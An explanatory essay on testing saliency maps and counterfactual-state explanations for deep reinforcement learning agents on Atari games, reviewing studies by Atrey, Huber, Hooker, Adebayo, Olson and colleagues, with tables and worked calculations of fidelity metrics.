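The original saliency map could still have been faithful to the network. Suppose an agent digs its tunnel in the same place in nearly every game. It has little reason to learn what tunnels have in common, and may only learn that a gap in one part of the wall usually comes before points. The original map and the maps from the altered games would then all be faithful, because the network's output depends on that gap and depends less on a gap elsewhere. People would have been mistaken to generalise from this tunnel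 to all tunnels. Atrey and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

The test assumes that a learned policy should treat equivalent situations alike. This is a reasonable standard for a good policy, but training doesn't guarantee that a policy will meet it. When the maps differ between two equivalent situations, the agent may have failed to generalise.

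The experiment also didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, which is the behaviour in the hypothesis. It only compared saliency maps. Continuing the game from the altered states and counting how often the ball went towards the new tunnel would have directly tested the claim about aiming.

### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps almost always marked the player's figure, but they often marked the displayed score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could have learned something like a lookup table that gives the next move for each score.

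They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- **Reset:** set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** choose a number from 0 to 200 and show it for the whole game.
- **Falling:** start at 3,000 and subtract between 1 and 20 at every step.

They followed the first 1,000 steps of each game and averaged over 50 samples. The agent's reward differed from that in normal play under all four manipulations, usually because the agent died early. However, the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over time:

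| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes the correlations for the object map as insignificant for all but one manipulation, but in its appendix three of the four have p-values below 0.001, and only the one for the fixed score, at 0.20, is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, since even 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variance. They are also hard to interpret. Neighbouring steps of a game are similar, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. And when an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues kept its last reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which can make reward and saliency fall together.

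They conclude that the agent's behaviour cannot be inferred from the maps, because similar maps accompanied very different play. This is correct, but the same experiment also supports the maps. Changing the displayed score changed how well the agent played, so the agent does depend on those pixels, as the maps indicated. The maps could not show how the agent uses them.

A small example shows why the saliency could stay the same. Suppose an agent goes left when the score is 40, up when it is 60, and down when there is no score. Covering either score changes the action, so the score is salient in both cases. But if the display shows 60 when the agent should be acting on 40, the agent goes up instead of left. The saliency map measures only the effect of hiding the score, while the experiment tested the effect of showing a wrong one.

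The lookup-table hypothesis is therefore still possible, and it predicts that false scores would harm the agent's play. But unfamiliar displays could also have disrupted the network and produced much the same results, since the agent had never seen its score count down from 3,000. To separate these explanations, one could show the agent a score from another moment in its usual game and check whether it makes the move it usually makes at that moment.

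### Near and distant enemies

Atrey and colleagues also thought, from watching the maps, that enemies near the player seemed more salient. Their third hypothesis was therefore that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. They first recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that nearer enemies were more salient.

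| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For the object map, moving the enemies had almost no effect. The slopes lay between −0.033 and 0.013, and none was significant. In ordinary play, the results for the five enemies differed in direction. The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which fits the reported p-value of 0.35 exactly. The pattern that Atrey and colleagues thought they saw was therefore largely absent. This is good evidence that people can see false patterns in these maps.

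The blur map is less clear. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation there either, but in ordinary play all five correlations are negative and highly significant, so the impression was weakly correct, possibly because a blur centred on a nearby enemy also covers part of the player, which is almost always salient. When they moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed a significant effect. Judging from the p-values, there were roughly 400 altered frames for this enemy but only about 110 for enemy 2, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect.

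Here too, the behaviour in the hypothesis was not measured. An agent could avoid collisions by responding equally to enemies at every distance. It could also have memorised a safe route, in which case it might hardly need to see the enemies.

### What the three experiments refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as "an exploratory tool" for forming hypotheses, not as explanations. Their experiments support this. The claim about tunnels did not hold for tunnels in general, and the score's saliency barely changed while the agent's play got worse. A highlighted region and a suggestive piece of play therefore aren't enough to establish that the agent has learned a human concept or uses it as a person would.

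The score experiment supports the weaker claim that a map shows which pixels the output depends on, and the other experiments don't refute it. Researchers use computed measures of fidelity to examine a separate question, whether maps match the network's computation. The experiments also don't show that the 46 claims in the survey are false. Atrey and colleagues tested newly trained agents, called their choice of model arbitrary, and drew two of their three hypotheses from their own observations. They also expect repeated interventions to work poorly on agents with memory, because such agents can remember earlier states. The agents in Greydanus and colleagues' study had memory.

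### Later tests that change the environment

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) use the same reasoning without saliency maps in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. In one example, a T-shaped maze has a reward pill at its left or right end and a floor of grass or sand. They trained agent A only on mazes where the floor type always indicated the pill's side, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill side. In mazes with the same pairings as A's training, both agents went to the pill about 99 per cent of the time.

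The analysts then set the pill's location independently of the floor. Let $R$ be the pill's side, $F$ the floor and $T$ the end the agent chooses. The probability that the agent goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left is

$$P(T=\text{left} \mid do(R=\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T=\text{left} \mid F=f, R=\text{left})\,P(F=f),$$

where "do" means that the analyst sets the value instead of merely observing it. An agent that always goes left on one floor and right on the other gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Agent A's estimate was 0.536 and agent B's 0.996. Agent A had learned to follow the floor, which ordinary observation could not have revealed.

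The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested by hiding the opponent had a similar dependence. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent had a correlation above 99 per cent, and the saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles. The opponent apparently belonged in these maps, as the score did in the Amidar maps. The mistake was to assume that the agents used the opponent's paddle as a human player would, when they used it as a substitute for the ball. The researchers discovered this by converting another agent into a decision tree and reading its rules, and then confirmed it by changing the game.

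Hiding the opponent also creates an unusual picture, which might disrupt an agent for other reasons. A second test, called LazyEnemy, keeps everything visible but stops the opponent from moving after it has returned the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) do this by reading the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, while the ball is travelling towards the agent, repeatedly overwriting the opponent's position with its previous one. Their results suggest that dependence on the opponent's movement is common but not inevitable. The average score of an agent trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15, and that of a DQN from 19 to −15. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a different network, only fell from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap.

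Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 such variations of 33 games. They tested agents on 17 games and had about 130 people play 15 of these, with one variation of each. People's scores rose in 13 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10. Everyone played the variation after at least 25 minutes of the original game, so practice may explain part of their improvement. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), reports that agents trained on modified games learned to play them, so the modifications don't make the games impossible.

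A fall in score shows that an agent depends on something the experimenter changed, but doesn't always identify what that is. Removing the dangerous monkeys from Kangaroo cut the PPO agent's score from 13,525 to 0. This may be because punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the young kangaroo, so the agent learned to punch them and never learned another way to score.

Results can also differ between agents and between versions of the same test. Beylier and colleagues predicted from their saliency maps that recolouring the bricks in Breakout would harm a DQN, and it did. In Blüml and colleagues' experiment, turning all the bricks red didn't measurably affect a DQN, whose average score went from 123 to 144, but the same change lowered a DQN variant's score from 259 to 103. The agents came from different training runs, and the effect may depend on the new colour. One successful intervention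 therefore doesn't establish a general fact about an algorithm.

Beylier and colleagues also tested a prediction about choice, which is closer to the claims about strategy. Unlike the Breakout tunnel experiment, this one measured the behaviour in question. They trained agents on two versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball earned rewards, and in the other, hitting the second ball with the paddle also earned rewards. They then gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of importance in their maps, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball still sometimes went for it, and it had some importance in their maps too.

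### Has practice changed?

Experiments of this kind are easier to run than they were in 2020, because researchers can now choose from hundreds of ready-made game variations. Some researchers, including Beylier and colleagues, combine these variations with saliency maps. There is less evidence that such tests have become routine. Beylier and colleagues still describe interpretations of maps as rarely tested, citing the 7 per cent figure from the survey by Atrey and colleagues. Their use of this older figure suggests that nobody has published a newer count. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps and 5 on counterfactual states, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of the maps.

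Researchers have also recently criticized how rarely explanations are tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in only 128 of 18,254 papers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report the same neglect in work on agents, and that studies with people often ask only for their opinions. A study with people can show whether an explanation helps them, but it can't replace testing the explanation by changing the game, because people may find a false one convincing.

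Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test agents as behavioural scientists test people and animals, by systematically varying the environment and observing how the agents' actions change. They say most evaluations still measure how well an agent performs, not how it achieves the result. They focus mainly on agents built on language models, for which they consider such tests least developed.

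## Measuring fidelity: five methods on four Atari games

Testing a claim about an agent by changing its game requires a new experiment for each claim. If the claim fails, the map may have been wrong or someone may have misread it, as Huber and colleagues point out. Computed measures of fidelity don't depend on a person reading the map. A program checks whether the model responds most to the pixels that the map ranks highest, so researchers can score maps of thousands of game states. Huber and colleagues used two of these measures, which come from work on image classifiers, to compare five perturbation methods on Atari agents.

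### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE is the area under a curve of the class probability against the share of pixels removed, highest-ranked first. Here are invented curves for two maps of the same picture:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

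If we connect the points with straight lines, the area under map A's curve is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.29, where the first and last points count half. Map A gets the better score because removing its top quarter lowers the probability to 0.4. For insertion, a good map gives a large area.

Petsiuk and colleagues fill in the hidden pixels differently for each score. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred picture, because a sharp-edged region on a plain background can look like a separate object. For example, a classifier may label an oval region "balloon".

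A good score shows that the map's order predicts how the model responds to this kind of removal. Like the maps themselves, it can't separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of a strange picture. Deletion and insertion scores can also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence, which would explain RISE's good insertion scores. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real picture, while insertion starts far from it.

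### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the strange pictures by training networks on them. Their procedure is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Make a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the average colour.
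3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and average over five training runs.

A low accuracy means that the map found pixels the network can't do without.

ResNet50 labelled 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the labels was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like these. This means a steep deletion curve can be a poor guide to which pixels held that information.

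The next table gives the accuracy after retraining when different rankings decided which 90 per cent of the pixels to replace. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter, which doesn't use the network | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients, which average gradients between a black picture and the real one | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values in the backward pass | 70.4% |
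| Variance of the gradient over 15 noisy copies | 10.4% |

The three standard gradient methods did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested no perturbation methods.

Part of the difference may come from the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful rankings removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a retrained network can presumably infer from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better on ROAR than its own method, and that smoothing its own maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; newer workshop version 2026) reports that ROAR and a related measure, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

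ROAR also measures something slightly different from fidelity. It shows whether a new network can do without the pixels, not whether the old one used them. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates this, although they present it as support for retraining. Each data point has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the sign of $z$ is the label, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise, and $a$ is zero for all but four features. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. With retraining, this didn't lower the accuracy. Without retraining, the accuracy fell quickly, and they count this as an error of the older measure. But all 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. The original model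 did rely on them, and the drop in accuracy was a correct finding about that model.

For an agent, retraining would cause a further difficulty, because the new agent would play differently and reach other states.

### Randomising the network's parameters

A map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, one layer or block at a time, starting at the output layer, until no trained parameters remained. After each step they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map, using the rank correlation of the pixel scores and two measures of visual similarity. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the labels without learning any real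 connection between pictures and labels, so their maps should also differ from those of a normally trained network.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, produced almost the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. With integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation. An edge filter also produces pictures that look like saliency maps, without using a network.

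The test can expose a bad method, but passing it proves little. A program that used the network's parameters as the seed for a pattern of random dots would pass, because the pattern would change completely with every randomised layer, yet it would explain nothing. Whether a method fails can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did.

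### Inconsistent measures

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network, so researchers can't directly check whether a measure of fidelity is valid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether such measures at least give consistent results. They used one small network trained on CIFAR-10, four saliency methods (SHAP and three based on gradients or similar rules) and an edge filter as a control. Their main measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in class probability over $L$ removal steps:

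$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps. For map A in the first table, the drops are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the result is 2.9/5 = 0.58.

The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first when they were filled with random colours. Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the probability high for longer. This reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge filter among the best. One reason is that the edge filter gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little evidence.

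They then asked whether the ranking of the methods stays the same across pictures. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Some of this disagreement may be real, since one method can be better for some pictures and worse for others. Even so, a user can't rely on the best average score to decide which map to trust for the next picture.

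Different measures also agreed poorly. One alternative removes single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the drop caused by removing it. Across pictures, its results correlated with the AOPC at 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. The AOPC with average colour and the AOPC with random colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that tests on one network can show only that such measures may be unreliable, and they recommend using several of them. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of their tests to other measures. A measure can be consistent but wrong, so *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) examines four measures on a transparent model, whose correct explanations are known.

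### Agents, methods and settings

Huber and colleagues trained a DQN on each of four games. The agents play Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The researchers made maps for 1,000 states of each game with occlusion, the Atari blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. For LIME, they used three ways of dividing the screen into superpixels.

All these methods have settings, such as the size of the square, and people often adjust them until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead compared 4,918 combinations of settings by their insertion scores on ten varied states, and accepted only those that took up to three seconds per map. Occlusion with single black pixels scored 6.76 in the tuning test but took 10.9 seconds, so they used a 2-by-2 square, which scored 2.33. For SARFA, the limit lowered the tuning score from 7.03 to 1.46. The benchmark therefore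 compares what the methods achieve within three seconds per map, which isn't always their best performance.

It is also not entirely clear which SARFA formula Huber and colleagues used. SARFA's relevance term is $K = 1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the divergence between the other actions' shares before and after the change. The appendix of their preprint defines $K$ as $D$ itself, so a larger divergence would raise an object's score instead of lowering it. If removing an object lowers only the value of the chosen action, $D$ is 0 and the object scores 0, although SARFA should highlight such objects. In the earlier example with three actions, this object's score would fall from 0.62 to 0, while the score of the object whose removal makes the third action best would rise from 0.48 to 0.56.

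The journal version, published in July 2022, gives $K = 1/(1+D)$ but swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. The swap matters much less, since the score for the object whose removal improves the second action would be 0.54 instead of 0.55. The insertion results are the same in both versions, so the preprint's formula may be a misprint. Identical results don't establish which formula the program used, but the public code could.

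### The blur method and the output layer

Huber and colleagues first ran the parameter randomisation test, starting at the output layer. Most methods passed about as clearly as the best gradient methods had in earlier studies. LIME's maps stayed similar on one of the three measures, probably because all LIME maps of the same screen have the same superpixel borders.

The blur method was a clear exception, because its maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomised only the output layer. That layer turns the network's internal description of the screen into a value for each action, so a map that explains the choice of action should depend on it. To find the cause, they changed two parts of the method separately. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the squared changes for all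 actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring one region causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the weights of the output layer. The original score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\big]=\tfrac12\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2,$$

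where $n$ is the number of actions. A region that strongly changes the hidden layer therefore tends to score highly even with a random output layer. The change in a single action's value is one weighted sum, and both its sign and its size depend on the particular weights. Huber and colleagues similarly suggest that the original score measures a general change in the outputs.

The finding supports the criticism that the blur method marks regions irrelevant to the chosen move. This finding applies directly to DQN agents, whereas the method's inventors designed it for actor-critic agents with memory.

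### Insertion with two fills and two outputs

The insertion test starts with every pixel on the screen replaced by a filler and restores the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, in the order given by the map. Huber and colleagues ran the test once with black as the filler and once with random values, because Tomsett and colleagues had found that the choice of filler matters.

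They also recorded two outputs for the analysed action. The first is its value $Q$, divided by its value on the intact screen, which they use to measure how well a map captures the state value. The second is an estimate of the advantage,

$$\tilde A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}Q(s,a').$$

Like SARFA's shares, this estimate stays the same when all action values change by the same amount. It compares the chosen action's value with the unweighted average over all actions. The advantage would always be zero if measured relative to the agent's own policy, because a DQN takes the action with the highest value.

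The table gives the average area under the insertion curve for Ms. Pac-Man, with the standard deviation over the 1,000 states. Huber and colleagues tested grey occlusion and blurred SARFA later, when they suspected the fill was influencing the results.

| Map | $Q$, black fill | $Q$, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.54 ± 1.3 | 1.23 ± 1.6 | −0.52 ± 1.2 |
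| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 ± 0.2 | 2.98 ± 3.5 | −0.13 ± 0.3 | 0.44 ± 1.8 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 ± 1.3 | 1.00 ± 2.2 | 0.23 ± 0.4 | 1.12 ± 1.0 |
| Atari blur method | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.75 ± 0.7 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | −0.03 ± 0.8 |
| RISE | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | −0.01 ± 1.1 |
| LIME (Quickshift) | 2.49 ± 4.7 | 0.67 ± 1.1 | 0.94 ± 0.5 | −0.44 ± 1.0 |
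| Random map | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.85 ± 1.5 | 0.06 ± 0.3 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA is best for explaining the choice of action, and that occlusion and RISE are better for explaining the state value. Their results tend to support this, with several exceptions. With black fill, occlusion had the highest $Q$ score in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite (5.65 ± 3.1), but LIME was ahead in Breakout (7.48 ± 9.6) and slightly ahead in Space Invaders. SARFA had the highest advantage score in three games, but LIME scored higher in Breakout (0.71 ± 1.4, compared with 0.53 ± 1.1 for SARFA).

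The maps also fit the conclusion. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the displayed score, while all the other methods often did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move.

With random fill and the original settings, random maps had the highest advantage scores in two games. They scored 0.40 in Frostbite, where the best method scored 0.38, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, where the best methods scored 0.87. In these two tests, then, the methods ordered the pixels no more usefully than chance. The differences of 0.02 are too small to show that random maps are better, because the standard errors of the random maps' averages are at least 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders.

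The averages can be informative despite their large standard deviations. A standard deviation of 3.2 over 1,000 independent states would give a standard error of about 0.1, though the true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring game states are similar. But the scores vary so much from state to state that the method with the best average may give a poor map of a particular state. Each game also had only one agent, so the results may partly reflect these particular agents.

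I think the $Q$ scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Huber and colleagues divide by the value of the intact screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average height of 5.65 in Frostbite means the agent valued partly revealed screens far more highly than the complete one. A map can produce such a curve by ranking last the pixels that lower the value estimate, so that an enemy, for example, appears only at the end. Occlusion ranks pixels this way because its score keeps the sign of the change. The blur method discards the sign, which may partly explain its low $Q$ scores in three of the four games, even if it identifies which objects matter.

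### The same fill in the map and in the test

Black occlusion scores a patch by how much $Q$ falls when the patch turns black. Insertion with black fill measures how much $Q$ rises when the original pixels replace black ones. This test largely repeats black occlusion's own measurement in reverse, so black occlusion would have an advantage even if it were no more faithful in general.

This effect was large in Ms. Pac-Man. Changing the occlusion colour from black to grey lowered the $Q$ score with black fill from 3.08 to 0.32, below the score of a random map. With random fill, the same change raised it from 0.54 to 2.98. SARFA's advantage scores reversed in the same way when blur replaced black, although the agent and the game states were the same. Grey may suit random fill because random values between 0 and 1 average to a medium grey, and the network's filters add up neighbouring pixels.

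Huber and colleagues left out deletion because it resembles the way perturbation methods make their maps, but insertion does too. Using the insertion score to choose the settings may have made the problem worse.

The scores are still useful for a narrower question. Ms. Pac-Man has a black background, so blackening part of the screen mostly removes objects. A high score with black fill therefore means that the map correctly ranks objects by the effect of removing them. Huber and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question, such as which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, and then choosing a method and fill to match. A fairer way to compare methods could be to make a change that none of them uses, such as removing a ghost from the game state, and check which map best predicted the change in the agent's action values.

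## Generating a game state in which the agent acts differently

A counterfactual state is the agent's equivalent of a counterfactual image: a slightly altered game screen on which the agent takes a different action. The methods that edit photographs for classifiers are hard to apply to games. Olson, Neal and colleagues (*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2019) point out that game screens obey the rules of the game, and that copying regions from another screen or filling in holes easily breaks those rules. They instead trained a generator on screens from the agent's own games. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2021) describe the method in full and test it with people.

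### Separating the action from the rest of the screen

The agents are actor-critic networks that receive the last four frames of an Atari game. Olson and colleagues split each network in two. The first part, $A$, turns the frames $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, the internal state $z = A(s)$. The second part turns $z$ into the action probabilities $\pi(z)$. The agent stays fixed while they train three further networks:

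- The encoder $E$ compresses the current frame into 16 numbers.
- The generator $G$ draws a frame from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities.
- The discriminator $D$ tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone.

The encoder should keep everything about the screen except what is related to the action. The generator then has to get the missing part from the action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the picture. Three losses, averaged over the training frames, work towards this:

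$$L_{AE}=\lVert G(E(s),\pi(A(s)))-s\rVert^2,\qquad L_D=\lVert D(E(s))-\pi(A(s))\rVert^2,\qquad L_{Adv}=-\lambda\,H\big(D(E(s))\big).$$

$L_{AE}$ trains the generator to reproduce the original frame. With this loss alone, the generator learned to ignore the action probabilities, because the encoder's output was enough to reconstruct the frame. $L_D$ trains the discriminator, and $L_{Adv}$ trains the encoder to make the discriminator's prediction uncertain. $H$ is the entropy of that prediction. With six actions, it is 0 when one action has all the probability and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ when all six are equally likely. If the constant $\lambda$ is too small, changing the action probabilities barely alters the generated frame, and if it is too large, the frames become distorted.

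Small objects, such as bullets in Space Invaders, cover so few pixels that leaving them out adds little to the generator's error. Olson and colleagues therefore ignore errors of up to about 2 brightness levels out of 255, so that many tiny errors in the background don't outweigh a missing bullet, but bullets still disappear from some of the pictures.

### Searching the agent's internal state

To generate a counterfactual state, the generator needs new action probabilities. Giving the desired action a probability of 1 can produce unrealistic images, because the agent may never be that certain in play. Olson and colleagues search for a nearby internal state that leads to the desired action, and use the action probabilities from that state.

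Most lists of 256 numbers don't correspond to any internal state the agent would have during a game. To keep the search among realistic ones, they train a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks in which $E_w$ compresses $z$ to 128 numbers and $D_w$ restores it. Its loss is

$$L_{WAE}=\lVert D_w(E_w(z))-z\rVert^2+\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The first term makes the restored state accurate. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, keeps the compressed states close to a chosen distribution, which leaves fewer gaps where a small step would lead to a meaningless state. In a test, the agent chose its actions from restored internal states, and its average score didn't change.

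For a wanted action $a'$, the search starts at the compressed version of the current internal state and uses gradient descent to find

$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\;\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big).$$

The first term keeps the new state near the old one, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. The generator then produces the counterfactual state $s' = G(E(s), \pi(D_w(z_w^*)))$.

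The result may not be the nearest state with a different action. Raising the probability of $a'$ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the second term by about 3.9. The encoder $E_w$ gives every compressed state a length of 1, so the squared distance between two of them can't exceed 4. The search may therefore move very far to make an already preferred action almost certain.

### The altered internal state and the picture

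The search ensures that the altered internal state favours the wanted action, but the agent might not take that action if it saw the picture, for two reasons.

The generator receives only the action probabilities of the altered state. In Space Invaders these are six numbers, so two very different internal states with the same probabilities would give the same picture. Olson and colleagues tried giving the generator the compressed state as well, but saw no difference in quality and kept the simpler version.

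The generator is trained without running the agent on its images. It learns what screens usually look like when the agent has certain action probabilities, and an image may leave out the detail that the agent responds to. The only way to tell whether $s'$ makes $a'$ the agent's preferred action is to feed $s'$ back to the agent. This takes some care because the agent takes four frames as input and the generator produces one.

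Olson and colleagues argue that the probability of $a'$ on the new picture would be a misleading measure of quality, since it can be high for obviously fake pictures and for adversarial examples. This is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a picture that leaves the agent's action unchanged isn't a counterfactual state by their own definition, however realistic it looks.

Correlations can mislead here too, as with the beard that a generator might add to a face. The encoder has to discard everything that helps predict the action, including things the agent can't see. If an agent can't see its own ship but usually moves right when the ship is on the left, the generator may move the ship when the action changes.

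Some of the published pictures are easy to interpret. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of squares by hopping on them, the agent would go up and left if the square to its upper right already had the target colour. In Seaquest, the agent would turn its submarine around and fire if an enemy appeared on the left. But another Seaquest picture contains two submarines, which never occurred in the training data. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar failure in Ms. Pac-Man, where a picture made with this method to explain why the agent would move left doesn't contain Ms. Pac-Man herself.

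### Ratings of realism

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people without expertise in machine learning to play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate 30 pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The ten real screens received an average rating of 4.97. The ten pictures from the full method averaged 4.00, and the ten from a reduced version without the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder averaged 1.93.

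The difference between real screens and the full method was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). This is surprising given a gap of almost one point and 300 ratings of each kind, and it may depend on how the ratings were grouped. In any case, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The full method's large improvement over the reduced version is a clearer result.

### Finding the agent that cannot see its ship

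The second study tested whether counterfactual states help people find a flawed agent. Olson and colleagues needed a flaw that people couldn't see in ordinary play, and most of their attempts failed. An agent that saw half the screen stayed in that half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. This agent trained for 160 million steps and the normal agent for 50 million frames, and their average scores were almost the same.

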